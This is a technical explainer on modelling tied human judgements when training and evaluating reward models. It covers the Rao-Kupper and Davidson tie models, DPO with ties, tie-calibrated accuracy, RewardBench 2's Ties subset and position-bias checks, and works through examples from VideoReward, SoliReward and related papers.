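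The 1.61 in the third row is the threshold α, the natural logarithm of 5. An output that leads by exactly this threshold wins half of the time. As the gap grows, the probability of a tie falls more slowly in the Davidson model than in the Rao-Kupper model. A gap of 3 therefore means something quite different in the two models, and a developer can't reuse a cut-off from one in the other.

Discarding tie votes exaggerates the preference under Rao-Kupper but not under Davidson. In the earlier example, 40% of annotators choose A, 20% choose B and 40% choose a tie. Ignoring the ties gives a gap of ln(0.40 / 0.20), or 0.69. Davidson gives the same gap, while Rao-Kupper gives 0.49.

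A developer with several annotators per pair can test whether Rao-Kupper or Davidson fits better by comparing people who rarely call ties (θ = 2) with people who often do (θ = 10). If the true gap is 1, Rao-Kupper predicts that A gets 79% of the decided votes from the first group and 86% from the second, because people with a high threshold vote only when they perceive a large difference. Davidson predicts 73% in both groups.

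### What a tie does in training

The training loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the observed label. For a win under Rao-Kupper, that is −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(Δr − ln θ)))), which is the required-gap loss with m = ln θ. A required gap distorts the learned probabilities when there are no ties, but here the loss on tied pairs counteracts the widening by pushing their scores together.

The next table shows the size of each push or pull on the reward gap, again with θ = 5 and ν = 2.

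| Gap in favour of A | Win for A: Bradley-Terry | Win for A: Rao-Kupper | Win for A: Davidson | Tie: half label | Tie: Rao-Kupper | Tie: Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.648 | 0.417 | 0.231 | 0.284 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.404 | 0.334 | 0.381 | 0.570 | 0.166 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.084 | 0.185 | 0.482 | 0.912 | 0.315 |

The Rao-Kupper pull on a tie equals P(A wins) − P(B wins), so it can approach 1, while the pull from a half label stays below 0.5. The Davidson pull is half the Rao-Kupper expression, (P(A wins) − P(B wins))/2. Rao-Kupper therefore corrects large gaps on tied pairs most strongly, but it also does the most damage when a tie label is wrong.

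In the running example, with one vote for A and two ties, the pushes balance at a gap of 1.10 under Rao-Kupper and 2.01 under Davidson, compared with 0.69 for half labels. The gaps are larger because a small lead now mostly produces ties, which puts the scores on wider scales. They don't indicate a stronger preference for A.

### Setting θ from tie rates

If equal outputs tie with probability t, the Rao-Kupper formula gives t = (θ − 1) / (θ + 1), and so:

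θ = (1 + t) / (1 − t)

If equal outputs tie half of the time, θ = 3, and if they tie two thirds of the time, θ = 5. When θ is below 2, a tie is never the most likely outcome, even for identical outputs. In Davidson's model, a tie rate of t for equal outputs gives ν = t / (1 − t), so a rate of one half gives ν = 1. Chen and colleagues assume a tie rate of one half and therefore set θ = 3 and ν = 1.

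The t in this formula is the tie rate for equal outputs. The overall tie rate in a data set is lower because most pairs aren't equal. Suppose θ is 5 and the true gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2. Annotators would then call about 46% of pairs ties. A developer who put 46% into the formula would get a θ of 2.7, little more than half the right value.

The tie rates on VideoReward's test, 37% for text alignment and 59% for motion, give lower bounds on θ of about 2.2 and 3.9. Liu and colleagues chose θ = 5 for VideoReward by trial, which is above both bounds. Because the tie rates differ so much, a separate θ for each question would probably fit better.

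A developer can learn θ along with the reward model instead of fixing it, by training ln θ as an extra parameter that must stay above zero. This requires tie labels, because forced choices alone can't determine θ.

A tie model can also include the order term b, as in *LLMAdBench*. In the Rao-Kupper formulas, Δr becomes Δr + b when A is on the favoured side. Allowing ties makes the bias easier to see. With b = 0.2 and equally good outputs, forced choices split 55 to 45, while with ties allowed and θ = 5, the votes that aren't ties split 58 to 42.

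### Annotators with different thresholds

Using a single θ means assuming that every rater needs the same difference before naming a winner, but Zhao and colleagues' art experts differed widely in how often they chose ties.

Suppose half of the annotators have a θ of 2 and half have a θ of 10. On equal outputs they average 58% ties, so a developer would set θ at about 3.7. For pairs with a true gap of 2, the fitted gap is then about 2.6 if only the low-θ annotators judge them and about 1.2 if only the high-θ annotators do. If both groups judge the same pairs, most of the error cancels and the fitted gap is about 1.75.

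The damage is therefore greatest when annotators specialise, for example when one team labels all the coding prompts. Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes most of it. Estimating a separate θ for each annotator, while keeping one reward model for all, is more thorough if each annotator has judged enough pairs.

Even with the right θ for every person, a tie model with one score per output predicts the same tie rate for every pair with equal scores. Two answers that everyone finds equally good may produce nearly all ties, while a long and a short answer may split people evenly with hardly any ties, but the model gives both pairs the same probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss. These models also assume that two poor outputs are as likely to tie as two excellent ones with the same gap in score. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) relaxes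 that assumption.

### How forced choices shrink the gaps

What happens if people really do have a tie zone, but the form makes them choose? Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove a result about this case. They assume that the Rao-Kupper model is true and that annotators who would have called a tie pick either side with equal chance. A then wins a forced choice with probability P(A wins) + ½ × P(tie). An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind learns:

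fitted gap = Δr + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δr)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δr))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δr, so the fitted gap is too small. The error never exceeds ln((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.96 at θ = 5.

| True gap | Fitted gap, θ = 3 | Fitted gap, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 3.08 |

The gap shrinks by the largest proportion for near-equal pairs. When the true gap is close to zero, the fitted gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − t², where t is the tie rate of equal outputs. At θ = 5, the fitted gap is 56% of the true gap.

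The fitted gap between two outputs' scores always rises with the true gap, so the order of the outputs stays the same. This means a developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of several outputs is unaffected. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps, and rescaling all the scores by a constant would not restore them, because small gaps shrink by a larger share than big ones.

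Whether this is an error depends on what the scores are for. The fitted model predicts forced choices perfectly and misestimates only the score gaps in the Rao-Kupper model, which describe how annotators would behave if they had a tie option.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of pure guessing. In Rao and Kupper's account, a perceived gap inside the tie zone still favours one response. If annotators chose that response when ties weren't allowed, A would win with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δr)), and a Bradley-Terry fit would recover the true gap without shrinkage. Real annotators probably fall somewhere between guessing and following the perceived gap. An organiser can test this by showing annotators the tied pairs again without the tie option and checking how far the votes on each pair depart from an even split.

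### Testing the theorem on language models

Liu, Ge and Zhu first simulated preferences from a known reward function to compare learned gaps with true ones. Training a reward model with ties instead of forced labels reduced its average error by 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10. The direction agrees with the theorem, as expected, since the Rao-Kupper model generated the labels.

They then tried to undo the shrinkage in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which has no ties. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model using DPO with a correction based on the formula. Accuracy on test pairs was 53.3% without the correction, 55.8% with θ = 2, 60.4% with θ = 5 and 59.6% with θ = 10. All four figures are consistent with a test of only 240 pairs, which would give each a standard error of about 3 points. With a larger model and θ = 5, the corrected version beat ordinary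 DPO in 55.8% of the comparisons that had a winner when Llama 3 judged the answers, and in 53.7% when Qwen2 did.

These gains probably do not come from restoring the gaps. The method treats the model's current gap as the shrunken one, solves for the true gap and puts that larger number into the loss. The loss is lowest when the larger number matches the forced choices, so the model's own gap ends up even smaller. By this reasoning, a true gap of 1 at θ = 5 would end up at 0.33 instead of 0.58. To recover the true gap, the loss should be −ln(P(A wins) + ½ × P(tie)), with both probabilities computed from the model's own gap.

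The third experiment used explicit ties, but language models supplied the labels. Llama 3 and Qwen2 each gave a yes-or-no answer on whether two responses were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 as ties and Qwen 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. People labeled ties far more often on VideoReward's pairs, although the material was different.

Because ties were rare, the researchers built training sets with different shares of them and compared DPO under the tie model with ordinary DPO, which used the original winner of each pair. The tie version's win rate rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie.

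That last result can be explained by how DPO starts. The gap is initially 0 on every pair, and a tie produces no gradient at a gap of 0, so the tie version should not change when trained on ties alone. If it still beat ordinary DPO, then training ordinary DPO on winners among near-equal pairs had made it worse than the starting model. This is evidence against training on forced labels for such pairs, but discarding the pairs would have avoided the harm just as well. Liu, Ge and Zhu name the lack of human tie labels as their main limitation.

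### Human ties in VideoReward

VideoReward's training data include human tie labels. Liu and colleagues trained a plain Bradley-Terry model and a Rao-Kupper tie model under the same settings and plotted the reward gaps on validation pairs. The Bradley-Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable gaps, so they looked like clear preferences. With the Rao-Kupper model, the ties clustered near zero and the clear wins kept their large gaps.

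The accuracy figures, in per cent, are less uniform.

| Test | With ties: Bradley-Terry | With ties: tie model | No ties: Bradley-Terry | No ties: tie model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3 | 60.5 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Motion quality | 59.4 | 64.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Text alignment | 53.1 | 53.6 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
| Overall | 61.2 | 61.5 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| GenAI-Bench | 47.7 | 48.3 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

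For the "with ties" columns, the researchers tuned the tie threshold separately for each model, so the gains come from better separation of ties and wins, not from a better-placed threshold. The improvement on motion is larger than it looks, because calling every pair a tie would already score 59.1%. The plain model added almost nothing to that score, while the tie model added more than 5 points.

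The difference is half a point or less on text alignment and overall quality. Liu and colleagues average the three scores to get the overall figure, which may already cancel some of the plain model's false gaps. When the test leaves out ties, the tie model is slightly worse on visual and motion quality and slightly better on text alignment and overall, so modeling ties doesn't appear to reduce ranking ability much.

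The tie model uses a different loss from the plain model, and it also learned from tied pairs that the plain model never used. Training a third model with the plain model's loss and labels of 0.5 on those pairs would show how much the tie model's loss itself contributes.

### Why the same loss did worse in SoliReward

Lian and colleagues compared the Rao-Kupper loss with half labels, and half labels performed better. They trained three reward models for physical plausibility and deformity, then used each to train HunyuanVideo, a video generator, by reinforcement learning. Human fidelity is a benchmark score for whether people in the videos keep the correct anatomy, clothing and identity. The motion score comes from VideoReward.

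| Loss | Ties in the training data | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None | 77.63% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Half labels | 150,000 pairs of passing videos | 78.27% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Rao-Kupper | The same, plus 150,000 pairs of failing videos | 77.78% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

The tie model with the extra pairs was about half a point less accurate than half labels and led to clearly worse videos. It matched or slightly beat plain Bradley-Terry on accuracy and human fidelity, but its videos had the lowest motion score of the three. Before reinforcement learning, the generator scored 0.843 on human fidelity and −0.098 on motion.

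The two projects' results don't conflict, because a tie means something different in each. In VideoReward, a tie means that someone compared two videos and could not name a winner. SoliReward's annotators judged each video alone, so a tie between two failing videos doesn't show that they are equally bad.

Such labels have a strong effect on the tie model. If two failing videos have a true score gap of 3, the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 5 gives a tie a probability of 19%, but every such pair is labelled a tie. The loss gradient that shrinks the gap towards zero is then 0.79, compared with 0.45 for a half label. Training on many of these pairs makes the reward model insensitive to how serious a defect is, which is useful information while a generator still makes many bad videos.

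Lian and colleagues blame the failing pairs, and this is the most plausible explanation. But they changed the loss and the data together. To separate the effects of the two changes, they would also have to test half labels with the failing pairs and the tie model without them.

Their results also show that ties can matter more for later training than for accuracy. Half labels raised accuracy by only 0.6 points over plain Bradley-Terry, but they improved human fidelity substantially. They also raised human fidelity with a different reward model design, from 0.867 to 0.886.

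Lian and colleagues attribute this to how the training algorithm calculates rewards. It generates eight videos per prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each video's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four videos fail with a score of 0, three pass with a score of 2, and one passes with a score of 6 because it has a feature that the reward model overvalues. The video with a score of 6 gets a relative reward of 2.3, while the other three passing videos get about 0.3 each, so the generator mostly learns to copy the overvalued feature. If training on ties had led the reward model to give all four passing videos a score of 3, each would get a relative reward of 1.0.

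### Direct preference optimization with ties

DPO has no separate reward model, but it does have a reward gap. For two outputs A and B, the gap is:

Δr = β × ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) − β × ln(p(B) / p₀(B))

Here p is the probability the language model being trained assigns to an output, p₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Ordinary DPO uses this gap in the Bradley-Terry loss. Chen and colleagues used it in the Rao-Kupper loss with θ = 3 and the Davidson loss with ν = 1, and tested both on translation and summarisation.

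They constructed all their ties rather than using pairs that people had marked "tie". For translation, a model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions formed the clear pair, and the two non-identical versions with the closest scores formed the tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. With 496 possible pairs among 32 versions, the closest two must usually have had almost the same score, although a human reader might still have preferred one.

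In the summarisation data, people had picked a winner from every pair of summaries of online posts, so there were no ties. The researchers trained a model on all the pairs with ordinary DPO, then took the pair with the smallest reward gap for each post and labelled it a tie. This turned about 14,000 pairs, or 15%, into ties.

When the researchers added these pairs to ordinary DPO with the slightly better output as the winner, quality fell in all three tests. This supports the common practice of discarding close pairs when the only alternative is to force a label on them. With either tie model, adding the same pairs left quality about as high as with clear pairs alone.

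The tie models also reached that quality while staying closer to the starting model. The researchers measured this distance with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as they differ. Staying close is useful because a model that moves far from its start can lose abilities that the preference data don't cover.

Ties keep the trained model closer to the starting model because, when people have no preference between two outputs, the ideal DPO model leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The effect was stronger in translation, where half of the pairs were ties, than in summarisation. Ties kept even ordinary DPO closer to the starting model, but they lowered its quality.

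Reward gaps on new translation pairs show the difference most clearly. The table gives means and standard deviations at β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, with ties as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The mean gap on tied pairs is close to zero in every row, but the standard deviation after DPO on clear pairs alone is 13.2, which is larger than on the clear pairs. That model usually gave one of two nearly equal translations a much higher reward than the other, in no consistent direction. Rao-Kupper training reduced the standard deviation to 1.3.

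Chen and colleagues also used the gaps to sort 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs, choosing the outcome the tie formula made most likely. Under the Rao-Kupper rule with θ = 3, a pair counts as a tie when the gap is below ln(7/3), or 0.85. The Davidson rule with ν = 1 has a higher threshold of 2 × ln 2, or 1.39, so more pairs count as ties from the same gaps. Under the Rao-Kupper rule, a DPO model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties, compared with 75% and 72% for the model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss. The Rao-Kupper model's overall accuracy was 73%, and the Davidson model reached 74% under its own rule. Labeling every pair a tie would score 50%. Raising β to 1.0 lowered the two models' overall accuracies to 59% and 63%, since keeping a model close to its starting point also makes it harder to learn which pairs have a winner.

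## Testing a reward model on near-equal pairs

The standard test of a reward model uses only pairs that have a winner. *RewardBench* (2024) counts a model as correct on a pair if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, regardless of the size of the gap. Suppose two models rank every clear pair correctly, but one gives equally good answers a gap of 0.1 and the other gives them a gap of 5. Both get 100%, because the test doesn't measure how models handle near-equal pairs.

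A test of near-equal pairs needs labelled ties, preferably from several annotators who could choose a tie. The developer also shouldn't run the test data through the confidence filter used for training, because the filter would remove most of the near-equal pairs.

### Accuracy with and without ties

There are two common ways to measure accuracy:

ties-excluded accuracy = correctly ranked pairs / pairs with a human winner

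ties-included accuracy = (correctly ranked pairs + correctly predicted ties) / all pairs

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed the second measure for programs that score machine translations. Some of those programs use only a few distinct scores and often predict exact ties. Others, like most reward models, score on a continuous scale and almost never give two outputs exactly the same score. They can only predict a tie with the help of a cut-off, so that any pair whose gap is at or below it counts as one. The search for the best cut-off is called tie calibration:

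1. Sort the pairs by the size of the predicted gap, ignoring its sign.
2. Start with no predicted ties and count how many pairs the model gets right.
3. Raise the cut-off to the next gap, which turns that pair into a predicted tie, and update the count.
4. After the last pair, keep the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy.

Changing the model's prediction for a pair to a tie adds one to the count of correct predictions if people called the pair a tie, and subtracts one if the model had ranked it correctly. If the model had picked the wrong winner, the count stays the same because both predictions are wrong.

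In this example with ten pairs, a positive gap favours output A.

| Pair | Human label | Gap, model X | Gap, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wins | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | A wins | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | A wins | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | A wins | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | A wins | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | A wins | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | Tie | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 8 | Tie | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 9 | Tie | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | Tie | −0.6 | −2.8 |

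Both models rank five of the six pairs with a winner correctly, so their ties-excluded accuracy is 83%. The search separates them:

| Cut-off | Pairs right, model X | Pairs right, model Y |
|---|---|---|
| No ties predicted | 5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 5 |
| 3.0 (every pair a tie) | 4 | 4 |

Model X reaches 90% accuracy at a cut-off of 0.6, while model Y never exceeds 60%. At their best cut-offs, X is right all five times it predicts a winner, but Y is right only five times out of nine, because it also predicts winners for three of the ties. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for ties and wins, since a single accuracy figure can obscure poor performance on whichever is less common.

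Without tie calibration, the comparison can be very unfair. In the English-to-German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, 53% of pairs were ties, but the scoring program Metric-X predicted exact ties for only 0.7% of pairs. Its accuracy with ties included was 32.5% before calibration and 60.5% after, the highest of the programs tested.

A calibrated score should always be compared with the score for calling every pair a tie, which was 53.4% on these data. A program called REUSE also reached 53.4%, even though its scores were slightly negatively correlated with the human ones, because its best cut-off turned nearly every pair into a tie.

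### Choosing the cut-off on separate data

Tuning the cut-off on the test set inflates every model's measured accuracy through luck. Suppose one third of the pairs are ties and a model's scores are random. Its expected accuracy is 33% at every cut-off, so the search just picks the cut-off that happened to do best. By my calculation, this adds about 5 percentage points to the measured accuracy with 100 independent pairs and about half a point with 10,000.

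For large test sets, the greater risk is that the cut-off won't suit other data. Deutsch and colleagues chose cut-offs for the program BLEURT-20 on one year's translations and applied them to another's. For English to German, accuracy changed by only about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese to English, neither year's cut-off suited the other year's data, probably because 23% of pairs were ties in one year and 41% in the other.

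They nevertheless defend tuning on the test set, arguing that it allows a fair comparison between models whose scores are on different scales. That is reasonable for ranking models on a large benchmark, but less suitable for a developer who will use the cut-off in practice, for example to decide when to treat two answers as tied. The developer should choose the cut-off on separate prompts with a similar share of ties, fix it, and then measure accuracy on the test set. Reporting the test-tuned accuracy as well shows how much accuracy the fixed cut-off loses.

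A single cut-off may also fit some outputs better than others. About three quarters of the English-to-German ties were between two error-free translations. In the Chinese-to-English data, Metric-X's best cut-off mostly created ties between translations with high scores. Deutsch and colleagues suggest first finding a score above which a translation counts as perfect, then calibrating ties among the remaining pairs. A developer can at least check the accuracy of predicted ties separately for good and poor outputs.

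### VideoReward under both measures

Liu and colleagues reported both measures for VideoReward, with cut-offs tuned on the test data. The table gives percentages for their final model, two other video reward models and random scores.

| Model | Visual quality: no ties / with ties | Motion quality: no ties / with ties | GenAI-Bench: no ties / with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.9 / 47.4 | 49.6 / 59.1 | 49.8 / 33.7 |
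| VideoScore | 47.7 / 47.4 | 51.1 / 59.1 | 71.7 / 49.0 |
| VisionReward | 59.0 / 47.4 | 61.0 / 59.0 | 72.4 / 51.6 |
| VideoReward | 75.7 / 59.7 | 74.7 / 66.0 | 72.9 / 49.4 |

VisionReward ranked about 60% of the clear pairs correctly on visual and motion quality, but with ties included it did no better than random scores. The gaps between its scores contained some information about winners, but too little to beat calling every pair a tie. VideoReward and VisionReward were the top two models on GenAI-Bench, where VideoReward was half a point ahead without ties and 2.2 points behind with them. Liu and colleagues used only VideoReward's text-alignment score on that benchmark, because the older clips differed so much from its training data in visual quality and motion.

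On overall quality, VideoReward scored 73.6% without ties and 61.3% with them, which is 23 and 19 points above the respective baselines for random scores. With ties included, the expected accuracy of random scores at the best cut-off is the larger of t and (1 − t)/2, where t is the share of ties. The paper's appendix gives the larger of t and one half, but its own result of 33.7% for random scores on GenAI-Bench contradicts this.

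The baseline can also reveal errors in published results. A full search over cut-offs includes one above every gap, which labels every pair a tie, so the best accuracy it finds cannot be lower than the share of ties. Liu and colleagues report 39.1% on overall quality for LiFT, another model in the comparison, but calling every pair a tie would have scored about 42%. LiFT's figure was probably calculated differently or on fewer pairs.

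### Leaving close pairs out of the test

Some developers remove close pairs from the test instead of testing whether the model recognises them. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict how much a particular person would like an AI-generated image. About 15 people rated each of 5,077 images on a slider with five labelled points from "bad" to "excellent". For people who were not in the training data, the model ranked 66.3% of image pairs in the same order as the person's own ratings. HPSv3, a reward model that makes the same prediction for everyone, reached 64.3%.

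These figures count any difference on the slider, however small, as a preference. The researchers then treated small differences as ties and excluded those pairs. As they raised the margin for a tie to the distance between two neighbouring labels, their model's accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

The model did not change, so the whole rise in accuracy came from changing the test pairs. If half of the pairs are close, and the model gets 53% of those and 80% of the others right, its accuracy is 66.5% on all pairs and 80% after the close ones are removed. Maerten and colleagues conclude that the low initial figure came mainly from the rating scale, not from a failure of the model. This is plausible because people can't place a slider exactly, but accuracy would rise in the same way if the model missed small but real preferences.

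Having people rate the images again could settle the question. If they reverse their order on close pairs about half the time, the model had little to predict, but if they give the same order 75% of the time, the model is missing something. Until then, it is best to compare results at different margins only between models tested on the same pairs. The advantage over HPSv3 grew slightly at wider margins, which is better evidence for the model than the 80% figure.

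### Leaving out pairs that the model scores equally

A margin on human ratings at least tests every model on the same pairs, whereas dropping the pairs that a model itself scores equally tests each model on a different set. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) drops such pairs in its main results for image generation. Its Thinking Reward Model writes a checklist for an image, marks each item as passed or failed, and then gives a score from 0 to 10. It gave both images the same score in 12.2% of pairs on the GenAI-T2I benchmark and 20.7% on MMRB2-T2I. Qwen3.5-9B, the model it was built from, did so in 40.9% and 56.6% of pairs.

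An appendix gives half credit for equal scores, the average a coin toss would earn. The last row below is calculated from the half-credit figures and the tie rates. All figures are percentages.

| Treatment of equal scores | GenAI-T2I: Qwen3.5-9B | GenAI-T2I: Thinking Reward Model | MMRB2-T2I: Qwen3.5-9B | MMRB2-T2I: Thinking Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair dropped | 58.9 | 71.2 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
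| Half credit | 54.6 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 63.9 |
| Counted as wrong | 34 | 62 | 25 | 54 |

Dropping ties understates the improvement from training, because the original model is then scored on fewer than half of the MMRB2-T2I pairs, presumably the ones it finds easier. But it also makes the trained model look better than it should relative to judges that must pick a winner every time. Bai and colleagues report that their model beats GPT-4.1 on both benchmarks, with 67.9% against 65.8% on MMRB2-T2I. With half credit for ties, their model would score 63.9%, below GPT-4.1, assuming GPT-4.1 did have to choose in every pair.

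Qwen3.5-9B scores only 30.9% on the editing part of MMRB2, far below guessing, so the paper's image editing results seem to count equal scores as mistakes, as Luo and colleagues did in *EditScore*. Comparing published accuracies therefore requires knowing the tie rate and the rule for equal scores. Half credit also differs from ties-included accuracy, which gives no credit for a predicted tie when people preferred one output.

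### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which the equally good answers are known in advance. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer and give the correct colours similar scores.

The score is a weighted combination of two conditions. The first is that every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and the second is that the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Suppose a model scores the correct answers "red", "blue" and "green" at 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2, and the wrong answer "brown" at 3.9. The model meets the first condition, but it fails the second if the margin is measured from the lowest correct answer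 to the highest wrong one, because that margin is 0.3 and the correct answers span 0.8. In reinforcement learning, this model would reward a switch from green to red more than a switch from brown to green.

Rankings on the Ties subset often differ from the overall ranking. In the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the benchmark with 84.1 overall but scored 81.2 on Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b scored 80.5 overall and had the highest Ties score among the leading models, 90.6. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B came sixth overall but scored only 72.9 on Ties. With 102 prompts, a score near 80 has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so small differences could be due to chance.

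Some later work leaves out the Ties subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it because ties do not fit its evaluation setting, and keeps the other 1,763 of the 1,865 cases. Without Ties, the top Skywork model's lead over LMUnit-llama3.1-70b in average score grows from 3.6 points to 6.2.

The subset is a good test for arbitrary preferences between short, correct answers. It is less informative about pairs of long answers with different strengths, so a developer still needs human tie labels for those.

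### Histograms of reward gaps

If accuracy figures show that a model handles ties badly, histograms of its reward gaps can help explain why. The developer plots one for pairs that people called ties and another for pairs with a winner, where the gap is the winner's reward minus the loser's. In a good model, the ties form a narrow peak at zero and most wins lie well to the right, as they did for VideoReward's tie model.

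For ties, the developer can also check the direction of the gap by subtracting the shorter answer's score from the longer one's, or one system's score from another's, and looking at where the distribution of differences peaks.

| What the histogram shows | Earlier mistake to look for |
|---|---|
| Ties spread as widely as wins | Near-equal pairs had forced winners or were missing from training |
| Wins bunched around zero with the ties | The tie margin for training labels was too wide, or pairs that nobody had compared counted as ties |
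| Ties centred away from zero when plotted as longer minus shorter | Annotators shared a tie-breaker or habit related to length |
| Ties centred away from zero when plotted as system X minus system Y | One system's outputs always appeared on the favoured side |
| A second group of wins at large negative gaps | The software did not map answers from swapped showings back to the right outputs |

A small offset in the fourth row is normal if system X is better, since X will be slightly better in some of the tied pairs. The developer should also plot ties with mild votes separately from pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, because Zhang and colleagues found large gaps on disputed pairs as well.

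Gaps that cluster at both ends of the scale are another warning sign. Bai and colleagues saw this when they first trained their model with a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula. A wider gap always increased the reward, even when the order was already right, so the scores drifted towards the extremes. They replaced that reward with one that stops growing once the gap passes a set margin.

Another check is to score the same video with different prompts. The visual-quality scores should match because the picture hasn't changed, but Liu and colleagues point out that a video reward model can give different ones. They prevented this by having VideoReward compute visual and motion quality before it processes the prompt. This made the scores more consistent but didn't clearly help the model recognise ties. With ties included, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.0% on motion quality and fell from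 60.5% to 59.7% on visual quality.

### Predicted probabilities and vote shares

A Bradley-Terry model also predicts what share of people will prefer each output in a pair. To check this, the developer can group the test pairs by the predicted probability that the higher-scored output wins, for instance 50–60%, 60–70% and so on, and compare each group's average prediction with the share of votes the higher-scored outputs received. One vote per pair is enough if the groups are large. With 200 independent votes, a share near 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

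The test has to count tie votes the same way the training labels did. If training left ties out, the model should predict an output's share of the decided votes. If training gave ties a label of one half, the model should predict the output's share with each tie counted as half a vote for each side.

If the model predicts 93% where people split 70 to 30, its score gaps are too wide. Training only on unanimous labels from three annotators produces this error, and a required-gap loss or training for too long on pairs with a winner can have a similar effect. A prediction of 55% for the same split means the gaps are too narrow, usually because of half labels on pairs with a real preference or strong position bias in the training votes.

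For a tie model, the developer compares predicted and observed tie rates in the same way. If the model predicts too many ties at every gap, the tie parameter is probably too high. If the predicted rate is right overall but wrong for one group of prompts, that group's annotators may have needed a larger or smaller difference before naming a winner.

### Swapping the outputs

The last test applies to models that read both outputs together. The developer runs every pair in both orders, maps the answers back to the outputs, and counts how often the model picks the same output both times. Bai and colleagues did this with three general-purpose models that judged pairs of edited images from MMRB2.

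| Model | Accuracy, first order | Accuracy, reversed order | Same output chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% | 59.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 51.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 65.8% | 74.6% |

A model can have position bias even if its accuracy is similar in both orders. If the better image is on the left in half of the pairs, a model that always answers "left" is right 50% of the time in either order. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracies were almost identical, yet swapping the order changed which image it chose in 54.7% of pairs, more than the 50% expected from random choices.

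When a model changes its choice after the images are swapped, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy on those pairs is always 50%. On the pairs where they chose the same image in both orders, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were both right about 71% of the time. The larger model had higher overall accuracy because it was consistent more often.

Many reversals towards the same position in a trained reward model suggest that the developer trained on each pair in only one order, or forgot to change the label in the swapped copies. Reversals split evenly between positions more likely mean that the model can't distinguish the outputs. The developer should count reversals on labelled ties separately from those on wins, because a reversal on a tie may be harmless, but a reversal on a clear win means the model was wrong in one of the two orders.
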